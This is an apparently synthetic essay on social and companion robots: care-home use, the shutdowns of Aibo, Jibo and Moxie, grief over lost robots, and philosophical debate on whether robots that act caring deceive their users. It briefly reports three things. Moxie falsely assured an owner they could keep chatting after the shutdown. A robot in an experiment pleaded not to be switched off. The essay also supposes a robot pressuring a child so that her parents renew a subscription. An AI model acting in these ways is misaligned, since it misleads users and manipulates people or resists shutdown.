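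Researchers have hardly measured harm from dependence on social robots. Doing so would require records of users' meals, sleep and time with other people, for example, from before the robot arrived until after it left. It would also require a comparison group, because people who are already losing touch with their friends may be the most likely to want a robot. Until somebody does this, there is little support for claiming either that social robots commonly make people dependent or that they don't.

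### When a care home depends on a robot

A care home can come to rely on a robot even if none of its residents do. Staff might leave Paro, a robot seal, with a lonely resident and spend less time with that resident as a result, even if the resident isn't attached to the robot.

In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported a possible early sign of robots replacing human care in Canada. They had studied Paro in four care homes there and had also worked with Lovot. Staff or researchers were always present during sessions, and the team saw no case of replacement. But when they returned for a Paro they had left at a care home at the end of that project, they found that staff had been giving it to residents without supervision.

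Hung and colleagues had no safety concerns about this, but they describe it as a potential risk. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because they did not measure how much time staff spent with residents before and after the change. Those residents may have had as much human company as before, in addition to Paro. Some homes also leave Paro with residents on purpose, as in the Japanese trial that tested it with minimal staff involvement. The Canadian case does show that a researcher's presence changes how staff use a robot, so a supervised trial is a poor guide to what happens later.

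Wright's fieldwork gives reason to doubt that robots can easily replace staff. The nursing home tried Paro, Pepper and a machine for lifting people, and none of them saved labour. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood next to it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. Its routines became boring within weeks. Staff had to watch Paro closely, partly because one resident kept trying to remove its fur. Care workers also had to move, clean, start and store the machines, and repeatedly explain them to residents.

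This makes it less likely that a home could replace staff with these robots. Residents could still be worse off, because looking after the robots takes staff time away from them. A manager who buys robots to save labour may also cut staff before finding out that they don't save any. Khan and Blagrove worry that homes will use evidence of "bonds" with robots to justify such cuts. They want researchers to report the specific effect they found, such as a lower stress response, because nobody could mistake that for everything a care worker does.

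### Children who went along with robots

Relying on a robot's judgement is different from relying on its company, and an experiment on the first did measure an effect. *Children conform, adults resist* (Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) adapted a classic test of peer pressure in which people say which of several lines matches another in length. The answer is obvious, but the others in the room sometimes all give the same wrong one. In this version, the others were three small humanoid robots.

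Children aged seven to nine answered 87 percent of the questions correctly when they were alone and 75 percent when the robots were present. With the robots there, 74 percent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answers. Adults did not conform to the robots, although they did conform to a group of people.

A drop of 12 percentage points is substantial on a task this easy. Social pressure may not explain all of it, since a child could reasonably suppose that a robot measures lines better than they do. The experiment did not measure harm, because a wrong answer about a line has no consequences for the child, and it did not involve attachment, because the children had only just met the robots. A robot that a child has lived with for months might have more influence than three unfamiliar ones, or it might have less, since the child would have seen it make mistakes.

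## What happened when a robot was shut down?

Researchers cannot ethically take a robot away from a child just to see how upset the child becomes, but several companies have taken robots away from children by closing. Most of what is known about losing a robot comes from shutdowns, in which a product's working life ends because its maker discontinues it or fails. Owners may lose access to servers, the repair service or a familiar personality. The shutdowns of Jibo, Moxie and Sony's first robot dog went very differently.

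### Aibo: the repairs stopped

Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006 but kept repairing the dogs at what it called a "clinic". By 2014 it had run out of spare parts and suspended the service, according to Satō Narumi's *Remembering AIBO*.

The best date for the end of Sony's Aibo repairs is 2014. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) also gives 2014 as the year of Sony's announcement, and an independent company began repairing Aibos that same year. The press report that puts the end of support in 2013 may be counting the seven years for which Japanese manufacturers typically support electronic goods.

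That company was A-Fun, founded in 2011 by Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony engineer. It repaired Sony products that Sony no longer serviced. His technicians had also worked at Sony, but none of them had developed or repaired an Aibo. They had no plans or parts, and repairing the first dog took them four months. Orders then arrived from all over Japan, and according to Satō, A-Fun had repaired 400 dogs by about 2016.

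For *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024) interviewed Norimatsu and Emiko Norimatsu, who run A-Fun. They warn customers upfront that a repair can cost $700, will take at least two weeks and may fail. Their technicians don't remove scratches from the body. Owners see the marks as a record of their life with the dog, and have told A-Fun that it becomes a different dog without them. This account comes from a business that profits from owners' loyalty, but it suggests that some owners cared about one particular Aibo and would not have accepted a cleaner one.

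A-Fun could get parts only from other Aibos, and refurbishing one takes five or six donated dogs. Norimatsu's staff hesitated to dismantle dogs that people had treasured, so in January 2015 they held a Buddhist service for 17 of them at Kōfuku-ji, a temple in Chiba Prefecture, before removing the parts. By April 2018 the services had included about 800 dogs, according to Burch. Each dog wore a tag with its name and its owner's. The priest put pliers and circuit testers on the altar, and at one service a specially programmed Aibo recited the sutras.

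These services are weaker evidence of grief than they seem. A-Fun's employees attended in place of the owners, who had already agreed to let the company take their dogs apart. Some later donors had inherited an Aibo from a parent and felt guilty about throwing it away. Japanese temples also hold services for old sewing needles and dolls, so that people can dispose of them without lingering attachment. The 800 dogs were about 0.5% of the 150,000 that Sony sold.

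Still, A-Fun has more requests for services than it can meet, so some owners want a respectful way to part with a robot. Emiko Norimatsu told the researchers that many other owners threw away their broken Aibos after Sony's announcement, before they knew anyone would repair them.

### Jibo: the robot announced its own end

In March 2019, Jibo robots gave their owners a farewell speech that ended with a dance, according to Kamino and colleagues. The press reported the farewell as a lonely death.

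Owners learned from the speech that Jibo would lose abilities, which gave them no definite last day to prepare for. The original maker had closed the year before, and a later owner of the technology closed in 2023, so anyone who followed the news could have believed on three occasions that Jibo was finished.

The family therapist Pauline Boss introduced the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss without a clear ending. One kind occurs when a person is physically present but psychologically absent, as in advanced dementia. A Jibo that still sits on the kitchen counter but can no longer answer questions is a much milder case. Its owner may not know when to say goodbye, or may lose interest before the end and hardly notice it. Nobody has compared a gradual ending with a sudden one, so it isn't clear which is easier for owners.

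Delivering the news through the robot was practical because people who still used their Jibo would probably hear it. But a child could hear it before a parent had time to prepare an explanation.

### Moxie: a few days' notice

In the week of 10 December 2024, Embodied told owners of its Moxie robot that it was closing and that their robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie cost $799 at the time. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* pointed out that the robot was a fairly recent product and still on sale.

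Embodied explained in its *Closing FAQs* that its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. It could not name a closing date. Customer support, repairs and the parents' app would end. Embodied would not give refunds, but if someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to prioritize refunds for people who had bought a Moxie in the past 30 days, some as holiday presents. Customers with a payment plan had to contact their lender, so a family could still be paying for a robot that no longer worked. Embodied's terms allowed it to end the service without notice, and it described the warning as a courtesy.

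Embodied also gave parents a letter for their children. It was written as if from the Global Robotics Lab, which had sent Moxie into the world in the robot's fictional backstory.

Moxie was less well prepared for the shutdown. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf afterward. Moxie said it liked the idea, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together." This was false, since Moxie could not chat once the servers closed. Its language model had produced an affectionate reply that suited the conversation, and apparently nothing in its instructions prevented the mistake. Jibo's farewell was scripted, so its makers could at least check that it was true.

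Parents had to explain the closure and deal with their children's reactions. Longreads (2026) quotes one who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed," and another who hoped to have a couple of days to say goodbye. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father told his daughter that the company had run out of money, that somebody might buy it, and that she should play with Moxie as much as she could.

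Embodied had told owners that nobody could replace its cloud services with a local system. OSnews reported that a group of its former technical staff set out to build one soon afterwards. The result was OpenMoxie, a server program that owners run on a home computer.

Embodied announced in *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by 30 January 2025. To keep a Moxie working after that, its owner had to install a final update and set up OpenMoxie. Embodied offered no technical help and referred questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Aaron writes in *What Happens When Robots Die?* that OpenMoxie kept features such as daily missions and reading activities, but that many owners may have missed the update. Nobody has published a count of the robots that kept working.

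The servers apparently kept running for about seven weeks after the first announcement. The extra time was welcome, but children who had said a tearful goodbye in December could still have been talking to the same robot in January. Families would have been better off with a reliable date from the start.

### What the makers did differently

| | Aibo | Jibo | Moxie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Repairs continued for about eight years after production ended | Robots warned owners about four months after the company closed | "Within days", though the servers lasted about seven weeks |
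| Explanation | No more spare parts | Farewell speech from the robot | FAQ for parents and a letter for children |
| Repair | Sony until 2014, then A-Fun | None known | Ended with the company |
| Refunds | None known, but the dogs still worked | None known | None |
| Continued function | Until a part failed | Reduced without servers | Only with OpenMoxie |

Aibo's owners did best, mainly because their robot dogs did not need a server and Sony was still in business. After Sony stopped repairing the dogs, another company had time to learn how to fix them, whereas Moxie's owners had only weeks.

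Money also explains the difference in refunds. When Amazon ended service for Astro, a wheeled home robot, it refunded the full price of about $2,350 and added a $300 credit, according to Popular Science. Embodied could not have afforded this when it was closing in December 2024. A start-up that wants to treat its customers well if it fails has to set aside money for this before it runs out.

In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed Embodied's public statements and users' online reactions. They concluded that the company had missed opportunities to prepare people for their last interactions with the robot, and that it left parents to do the emotional, technical and explanatory work. The record supports them on all three kinds of work, since one parent might have to break the news, comfort a child and configure a server. The analysis cannot show how families coped if they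 did not post about it.

### Who people held responsible

Yang and colleagues also asked the 72 adults in their Moxie survey who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants most often blamed the company, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many thought a company that sold a product children would come to love had a duty to manage its finances properly.

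Democrats tended to blame the company and favour legislation, while Republicans placed more responsibility on parents and suggested solutions such as a monthly fee. Participants without children more often criticised the decision to buy the robot, and one advised parents to "get them a dog". Those with children talked about how to guide a child through the loss.

These differences are tentative because each group was small and the researchers sorted written answers into themes. The question also presupposed that the children had suffered and that somebody was responsible, so participants who thought the children would soon be fine had no obvious place to say so.

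### What people write when a robot stops working

*Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) examines how people on Twitter mourned several robots, including Jibo, Kuri and Opportunity, a NASA rover on Mars. The researchers removed identifying details from a set of tweets and asked participants whether each was about the death of a person, an animal, a robot or some other object. Participants thought most were about people.

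This shows that people use similar words for very different losses, but not that they feel the same about them. A reader who sees "I'll miss you" without a name will guess that it refers to a person, because such messages usually do.

The researchers also used software to analyse a larger set of tweets. Most of those about Opportunity addressed the rover as "you" or called it "he" or "she". But people used "R.I.P." almost exclusively for humans and animals.

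None of these people had lived with Opportunity, which was on Mars, and Kuri's maker cancelled it before it went on general sale. People can therefore use the language of mourning for a robot they never owned, perhaps because they admired it or because others were doing so. A sad tweet about Jibo may come from someone who talked to it every morning, but readers cannot tell from the wording alone.

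### Experiments on switching robots off

In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues tested whether people would switch off a robot that begged them not to. According to Oberlender and Erel's summary in *"It was Tragic"* (2025), people tended to leave the robot on when it protested emotionally, and credited it with more human traits. Participants had nothing to lose by leaving it on. They may have pitied the robot, but they may also have been curious about what it would do next, or have taken its objection as a sign that the experimenters wanted it left on.

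Other experiments suggest that the response depends on both the person and the robot. Oberlender and Erel cite a 2024 study in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. In an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people hesitated longer before switching off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable.

But people's reluctance has limits. Bartneck's group also told participants to smash a small, bug-like robot with a hammer. Kamino and colleagues report that everyone obeyed, though many seemed to feel bad about it.

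Oberlender and Erel studied a more ordinary situation, in which someone presses the power button and the robot doesn't protest. They used an industrial robotic arm with no face or voice. Forty students each spent about two minutes sorting screws while the arm leaned over and nodded as if it were interested. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to stop it from overheating.

For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before losing power, in a movement the researchers had designed to look like falling asleep. When describing the experience, 17 of the 20 students who saw the collapse used negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold up. Most others in the second group said it was going to sleep or returning to its place.

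Students may not have meant "dead" very seriously, since people say the same of a phone battery. But 11 of the 14 who discussed their response to the collapse described it negatively, and one called it "tragic". The experiment supports a modest design rule that a robot should not slump when someone switches it off. It does not show whether looking sleepy mattered, because the sleep-like movement was also slow and controlled. An arm that lowered itself smoothly without looking sleepy might have done just as well.

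The gentler ending also made the robot seem more alive. Students who saw it rated the arm higher for animacy (effect size 0.78) and intelligence (0.81). They also found it somewhat more likeable, though that result was borderline. Seeming alive is harmless if the robot will be back on in the morning, but it could cause trouble before a permanent shutdown, because a child who sees a robot fall asleep will reasonably ask when it will wake up.

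### Is it bereavement?

Yang and colleagues use "robotic bereavement" to mean grief at the involuntary loss of a robot with which someone has formed a significant bond. They describe the effects on children as devastating, and cite other scholars who think people's attachment to robots is sometimes equivalent to their bonds with animals or other people.

Some people were clearly very upset. The stronger claim, that losing a robot is like losing a person or a pet, needs evidence about how many owners felt this way, how intensely, and for how long, and viral videos provide almost none.

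Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for videos of the shutdown and got 280 results, but only 11 were distinct videos about it. They also report that Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. If the number was only 10,000, the videos would represent about one family in 900. Most parents do not film a crying child and post the result, so the videos are compatible with almost any rate of distress. Videos in which a child sobs are also the most likely to spread.

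Timing is an even bigger problem, because in many of the best-known videos Moxie is still talking. They show children who have just heard that they will lose the robot, but not how those children felt once it was gone. Some may have grieved for months, and others may have moved on to a new toy by Christmas. The boy in Toronto who cried that his family had killed his reading robot calmed down when it restarted, so his case is little evidence of how children react when a robot never restarts.

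Interviews provide more detail, though about few people. Kamino and colleagues spoke to 13 owners in the Tokyo area, aged 31 to 76, whose robots were Sony's current aibo, Groove X's Lovot, or RoBoHoN, a small humanoid from Sharp. One woman said that if her aibo failed to wake up, it would feel like losing a pet. Another had chosen a robot because she feared the death of a real dog, and now feared the day when Sony would end its support. The researchers compare such feelings to anticipatory grief, or grief before an expected loss. But the makers still supported these robots, so the owners were predicting how they would feel after a shutdown, and people often misjudge their reactions to future events.

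One family's experience shows how hard it can be to separate grief for a robot from grief for a person. A woman spent her last moments in hospital with her robot dog, an aibo, because the hospital allowed the robot in but no human visitors. Her son took it home, and because he looked like his mother, it kept coming up to him as if it were searching for her. He and his wife found this so painful that they erased its memories, but they still play with it at the time of day when his mother used to. They would probably be very sad to lose it, and much of the sadness would be about her. His wife laughed and told the interviewer, "I turn its power on and off all the time at my convenience," but she also worries about what will happen to it when she herself dies.

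A better study would contact a random sample of everyone who bought a particular robot. It would ask about sleep, mood and schoolwork a week after the shutdown and again six months later. It would also need comparison groups, such as children who had lost a pet or a favourite toy. Without them, researchers might mistake ordinary childhood disappointment for bereavement, or overlook real bereavement. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) observe in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* that data on children who form relationships with AI are scarce.

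### Grief that other people dismiss

A loss can also be harder to bear if nobody else takes it seriously. Kenneth Doka, a bereavement researcher, used the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate, so the mourner gets little sympathy and has no accepted way to mourn. People may experience it after a miscarriage or the death of a former spouse or a pet. The grief can be mild or severe, because the term is defined by how others respond.

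The idea fits robots well. A RoBoHoN owner told Kamino and colleagues that she no longer thought of hers as an object, but knew that other people saw it as something like a toy and that someone might one day throw it out as bulky waste. Some participants in the Moxie survey had little sympathy for families, and one asked what kind of parent would buy a child such a thing. A parent who expects that reaction may not tell a teacher why their child is upset.

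A-Fun used the words "donation" and "foster parent", put the dogs' names on tags, and let owners believe that their Aibo would live on in another one. Owners usually reacted well, according to Emiko Norimatsu. One RoBoHoN owner was also pleased that Sharp's staff treated her robot as a living thing during a repair.

Nobody has tested whether recognition of this kind reduces grief over a robot. It might comfort grieving people or encourage them to think of the robot as something that can die. Moxie's case is also mixed, because the crying children attracted much public sympathy along with the criticism of their parents.

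### Proposals for planned endings

Cagiltay and colleagues recommend that companies design a robot's last weeks as carefully as its first, so that users can detach in a healthy way. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for companion chatbots. Kamino and colleagues also suggest making robots that owners can repair, and offering ways to end the relationship that give owners some closure, such as passing the robot to someone else. Sony and Groove X already refurbish returned robots for new homes.

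Other proposals are meant to keep the robot working. Aaron recommends software escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and documentation and releases them if the company fails. He also wants companies to provide support for a minimum period and publish technical documents. A school with its own technicians might benefit from these measures. Most families could not do much with source code, and escrow does not cover the cost of running a server.

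Consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 to look into products that depend on a maker's software. They wanted guaranteed support periods and core functions that work without the internet. Popular Science doubted that working offline was feasible for a robot like Moxie, which needs a remote model to hold a conversation. Yang and colleagues suggest building such robots to have all their abilities online, fewer on a home network, and a basic set with no connection. Participants in their survey had similar ideas, such as a final update that would let Moxie play recorded replies. These replies might comfort a child, or might remind them every day of what the robot used to be able to do.

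Someone also has to decide what happens to the robot's memories. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) proposes an end-of-life stage for robots that adapt to their users, in which the maker deletes or archives personal data and supports people who have become attached. These aims can conflict. Deleting everything protects privacy, but the RoBoHoN owner did not want to erase her robot's memory in her lifetime because it held their "accumulated history". A Lovot owner would be grateful to have his robot's memories in a new body if the old one burned, while an aibo owner found the idea of such a copy confusing and wondered whether it was right. Since owners disagree, the sensible policy is to let each one choose. Embodied planned to delete its data when it closed, but any buyer of the company would have received the data and decided how to use it.

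The most common objection in the Moxie survey was cost. Participants asked who would pay to run servers for a bankrupt company, and one said that if a company can't afford to stay open, nothing can be done. This is a good argument against ordering a bankrupt company to keep its servers running, but a weaker one against making companies prepare in advance, for example through the insurance or escrow funds that Yang and colleagues suggest.

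Suppose that a company has sold 10,000 robots and that each costs $5 a month to run. These figures are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. A year of service after the company closes would cost

10,000 × $5 × 12 = $600,000

A company that has just failed to raise money will not have a fund to pay for staff and servers unless it set the money aside earlier. Setting aside $60 from each sale, about 7.5 percent of Moxie's price, would have been enough. The fund would have to be out of reach of the company's creditors.

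Supervision is a harder problem than money. Embodied's software previously alerted parents to worrying remarks, but when the company released OpenMoxie, it disclaimed all responsibility for how the robot worked afterward. A family that keeps a talking robot running without its maker may have no one whose job is to notice when it gives a child bad advice.

Other participants opposed continued service because they thought the bond was unhealthy and that children should be playing with other children. Some added that loss is part of life and that Moxie's end could teach a child to cope with it. Keeping the robot going would prolong any harm the bond does, but there is little evidence either way on whether Moxie made children dependent. Even a parent who wanted the relationship to end would probably not choose to end it with a few days' notice just before Christmas. One participant suggested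 a "managed phase-out program", which would suit both sides better. The robot might make its conversations shorter each week, tell the child truthfully when it will stop, and suggest things to do with other people.

Nobody knows whether a phase-out would work, but researchers could find out without taking away anyone's robot early. They often lend robots to families for a few months and then collect them. Half the families could have a planned farewell over the last few weeks, while the other half had the usual collection. A month later, the researchers could ask both groups how the children were doing.

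## Is a robot that acts as if it cares deceiving its user?

Heather, the owner who asked Moxie about keeping it on her shelf, also told the robot she loved it. Popular Science reports that Moxie smiled, answered "I love you too" and told her that her friendship meant a lot. People in the debate over social robots disagree about whether such a display deceives the user and, if it does, whether that is wrong. Few of them think a machine like Moxie feels anything when it says such things.

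### The argument that robot pets depend on delusion

The best-known objection dates from the time of the first robot dogs. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, opposes giving robot pets to lonely older people as companions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot pet has no experiences, so it cannot love its owner or share anything with them.
2. The most important benefits of having a pet come from a relationship with a creature that does have experiences.
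3. A person can get those benefits from a robot only by believing, perhaps unconsciously, that it has feelings.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
5. It is therefore wrong to make a robot, or give someone one, in the hope or expectation that they will form such a relationship with it.

Sparrow calls the duty a weak one and accepts that some self-deception may be virtuous. He thinks "unethical" is too dramatic a word for an owner who finds happiness with a robot, and he blames whoever encourages the mistake. Sony did so in promotional material that called Aibo a companion "with real emotions and instincts". He does not object to a robot dog as a toy, which he compares to a television or a spinning top. He also says his argument would no longer apply if somebody built a robot with a real personality.

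Sparrow uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment to argue that a pleasant illusion can be bad for someone. Suppose a family connects a bedridden grandmother to a virtual reality so convincing that she thinks she is skiing and going to dances, when she is actually in a drab nursing-home room and hardly anyone visits. Few people would call this a satisfactory answer to her loneliness, even if she enjoyed it. Sparrow concludes that illusory experiences count for nothing in a human life.

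The example supports a weaker conclusion, because in it the machine takes up the grandmother's whole life and her family has stopped trying to give her anything else. Seeing a robot seal a few times a week would leave the rest of her life unchanged.

The claim that the benefits depend on a false belief is also doubtful. In the Australian trial, the disabled Paro did about as well as the working one for residents' mood, and in Auckland part of the benefit may have come from conversation between residents. Neither effect requires anyone to believe that Paro has feelings. Sparrow concedes in a footnote that robot pets could plausibly give people something to talk about. He can still say that this isn't companionship, but then his argument doesn't apply to a care home that uses Paro as a pleasant object to hold and discuss.

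### Owners who know and play along

Some owners seem to feel something like companionship while knowing what the robot is. The Christian Science Monitor described an owner named Boutchia who was selling her robot dog, Lila. When a buyer arrived with $850, Boutchia felt so guilty that she kept the dog. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," she said, but she had become protective of it.

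Sparrow answers that if such an owner really loves the robot as people love a living pet, she must hold "mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level". This is hard to test, because he treats the affection itself as evidence of the belief. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophers' work on that puzzle to reject the charge that people who care about robot pets are being sentimental. Turning down $850 is more than most people would do for a character in a film, but people also refuse to sell a grandfather's watch even though they know it has no feelings.

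In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three accusations: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are not real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not.

He replies that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want people to find the robot easy to communicate with. Even a deliberate illusion can be acceptable, since nobody objects to showing small children films with talking rabbits.

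His reply about unreal emotions depends on what "real" means. If it means "not artificial", he replies that people already respond happily to artificial characters in films and games. If it means that an emotion must express a true inner self, he points out that this is a fairly modern, Western idea about people, and that some Buddhist and other Asian traditions deny such a self exists.

On pretence, he argues that nobody sees a thing independently of context. A robot may appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no reason to treat only the first as the truth. He adds that it is paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented owners that their experience is an illusion.

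His point about contexts is the least convincing, because what a robot can do doesn't depend on how it appears. If a woman expects her robot to notice when she falls, and it can't, she won't get help from it, however real its concern seemed.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, develops a stronger comparison, with stage magic. On this view, the designer and the user create the illusion together. People who watch a magician saw a woman in half know that it is a trick.

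But the comparison with a trick holds only if the audience knows it is watching one. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) accept the comparison for people who know something about robots, but think it works less well for very young children and for older people with cognitive impairments, who are among the main users of companion robots. In *Robots Like Me*, Wachsmuth (2018) recalls a discussion in which a student made much the same objection. When another student said that people like being deceived, for instance by an exciting film, the first replied that letting yourself be deceived is different from deceiving someone else.

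Wachsmuth argues that care may not need to be sincere to do good. Doctors and nurses learn to keep an emotional distance from patients, who still benefit from their care. This is a fair point about comfort, but a detached nurse still understands that a patient is in pain and has a duty to help. A nurse's kind manner is usually a reliable sign of both, but a patient who interprets a robot's manner the same way may be mistaken.

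Wachsmuth describes his 92-year-old aunt, who felt she had lost her dignity because she had to wait for staff to change her diapers. Her case supports building a machine that can change diapers, but it doesn't show that the machine should also act as if it cares.

### When the user cannot play along

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to tell a robot cat from a living one. The duty Sparrow describes, to see the world accurately, can hardly apply to someone who has lost the ability to do so. The remaining question is whether other people may encourage the person's mistake or leave it uncorrected.

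The argument for letting a resident believe that her robot cat is alive is that comfort can matter more than accuracy. If a care worker tells her the cat is a machine, the resident may be upset, forget the explanation by the evening, and be upset again when she next hears it. She gains very little from the truth because she cannot use it to plan or decide anything.

The comfort a resident gets justifies deceiving her only if it depends on the false belief. Someone who enjoys stroking warm fur would enjoy it just as much if staff called the cat a robot from the start. Where the belief does matter, it can also cause distress, as it did for the woman who thought her robot cat had died, or danger, as it did for the resident who kept getting up to fetch milk. So carers have to judge what a particular resident is likely to do because of her belief. They should also be suspicious of their own motives,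 because a calm resident is less work for them.

### Deception that nobody intended

Makers of companion robots can say they never meant to fool anyone. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whose view Sharkey and Sharkey discuss, hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Sorell and Draper do not count Paro as deceptive, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal.

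Sharkey and Sharkey reply that intention seems less important from the deceived person's point of view. If a user believes that a robot cares about her, they say, she is deceived whether or not anyone intended it. Birds, for example, avoid the viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch, although the viceroy does not intend to deceive them. Similarly, care homes give some people with dementia ordinary baby dolls as therapy. The dolls' makers designed them for children, but some residents believe that the doll is a baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

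They would judge such deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, and don't conclude that all of it is wrong. They describe two sorts of harm. One comes from believing that a robot has feelings. A child might come to prefer a companion that puts up with selfish behaviour, or relatives might visit an old man less often because the robot seems to keep him company. The other comes from overestimating what a robot understands. A robot looking after children might fail to distinguish a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also focuses on how deception affects the person deceived, and argues that the long-term consequences deserve more attention.

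A practical advantage of this approach is that a company that learns from customer reviews that people misunderstand its product cannot excuse itself by saying it only meant to entertain them. Intention still matters, because a company that sets out to mislead people deserves more blame than one that could not have foreseen the misunderstanding.

Judging deception by its harms has two weaknesses. Much of the evidence of harm is missing, and Sharkey and Sharkey admit that some of their concerns are speculative because nobody could ethically leave babies with robots to see what happens. The approach is also hard to apply to deceptions that seem wrong but do no harm. Suppose a family secretly replaces a woman's dead cat with a robot and she never finds out. Her mood and health are as good as before, but many people would say her family had wronged her.

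### Does accepting simulated feeling change what people expect of each other?

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s, has long objected to machines that act as if they care. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, quotes her earlier view that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, applies the objection to chatbots. She summarised it in an interview for Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, and her argument there has four steps:

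1. A chatbot feels nothing, so it can only pretend to have empathy.
2. People naturally hear a voice that says "I" as a person, so for many of them the pretence becomes "empathy enough".
3. The chatbot is always supportive and never causes friction.
4. People begin to judge their friends and family by that standard, and find fault with them.

She worries most about children, who develop an inner life by taking in the people around them. MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?* quotes her as saying that a child who talks to a chatbot has nothing to take in, because "there is no caring person."

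The risk that users will come to expect too little friction from people depends more on how a companion behaves than on whether it feels anything, so Turkle's claims about machines and about people are less closely connected than she suggests. A companion that really loved its user but praised everything they did would still set an unrealistic standard for friends. A machine can also avoid setting that standard without feeling anything. Aibo sometimes ignored its owner, and Moxie gently insisted when a child refused to help.

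Research is needed to show whether people's expectations actually change. In the interview, Turkle's evidence is that many people tell her a machine's empathy is sufficient. This shows that they accept it, but not that they have become more demanding of their friends. Some may have turned to a machine because their friends had already let them down. A better test would ask people and their friends about the friendship before one of them gets a machine companion and again a year later, and compare them with similar people who did not get one.

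### Who profits from a one-sided bond

Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher, warned in 2011 about one-sided bonds between people and robots. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he was concerned that a person may come to trust a robot and feel attached to it, while the robot feels nothing in return and a company controls the robot's behavior. The company could then use the attachment to sell things.

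The argument does not require owners to believe anything false, so pointing out that they know and play along does not answer it. Boutchia knew that Lila had no feelings and still gave up $850 out of guilt. An owner like her might also keep paying for a subscription because cancelling felt cruel. Companies have had the chance to take advantage of this, since Sony sells cloud plans for aibo and Embodied planned to charge parents for new Moxie content.

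Charging for a service is not exploitation in itself, but it would become so if, for example, Moxie told a child that it would be lonely unless her parents renewed. There is no sign that Embodied did this. Scheutz warns of a power that companies have, but no one has shown that they commonly use it. Sharkey and Sharkey add that a child may tell an internet-connected toy things without knowing how a company might use them.

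### Three kinds of deception

Danaher thinks the debate has confused several things. He says a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves a further purpose of the robot or someone else. The signal may be a sentence, a gesture or the robot's appearance. He divides robot deception into three kinds by what the signal misrepresents.

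| Kind | What it misrepresents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the outside world | A medical robot tells a healthy patient that she needs treatment |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability that the robot seems to have but lacks | Moxie says "I love you too" |
| Hidden state | An ability that the robot has but conceals | A robot looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording |

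A robot's false statements about the outside world raise few new questions. If it is wrong for a doctor to lie about a patient's health to sell unnecessary treatment, it is also wrong to have a robot do it. Many people would also excuse a robot's lie if they would excuse the same lie from a person, such as one told to protect someone from a violent pursuer.

Mistakes are harder to classify. Moxie's false assurance to Heather that they could "keep chatting" was only an error by Danaher's definition, because it apparently served no further purpose, but by Sharkey and Sharkey's definition Heather was deceived if she believed it.

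Danaher argues that a robot that says "I love you too" is usually not deceiving its user. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so people judge whether someone loves them by how that person behaves. Danaher thinks they should judge robots in the same way, a view called ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as if it loves you, in all the ways that matter, you should treat its love as genuine. His claim is that behaviour is the best evidence of love, not that love is nothing more than behaviour.

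Judging a robot by how it acts sets a higher standard than it may seem to. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, so you would need to check whether its gaze follows you and whether it can describe your clothes. Similarly, one affectionate sentence is weak evidence of love. A person who loves you also worries about you and helps you when it is inconvenient. Moxie could do little of that, so Danaher would probably call its affection incomplete rather than false.

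But how a robot's behaviour came about is also evidence of whether it cares. When an actor says "I love you" with perfect conviction, the audience knows he may not mean it because he is following a script. Moxie was following Embodied's instructions, and would probably have said something similar to any owner who said "I love you". Danaher argues that a robot's lack of flesh or a brain should not outweigh its behaviour, but he deals less fully with how the behaviour came about. In Moxie's case, that is a good reason to doubt that the words meant what they would mean from a person. An adult like Heather may well have known this, but a six-year-old who didn't would come away with the false belief that Moxie loved her.

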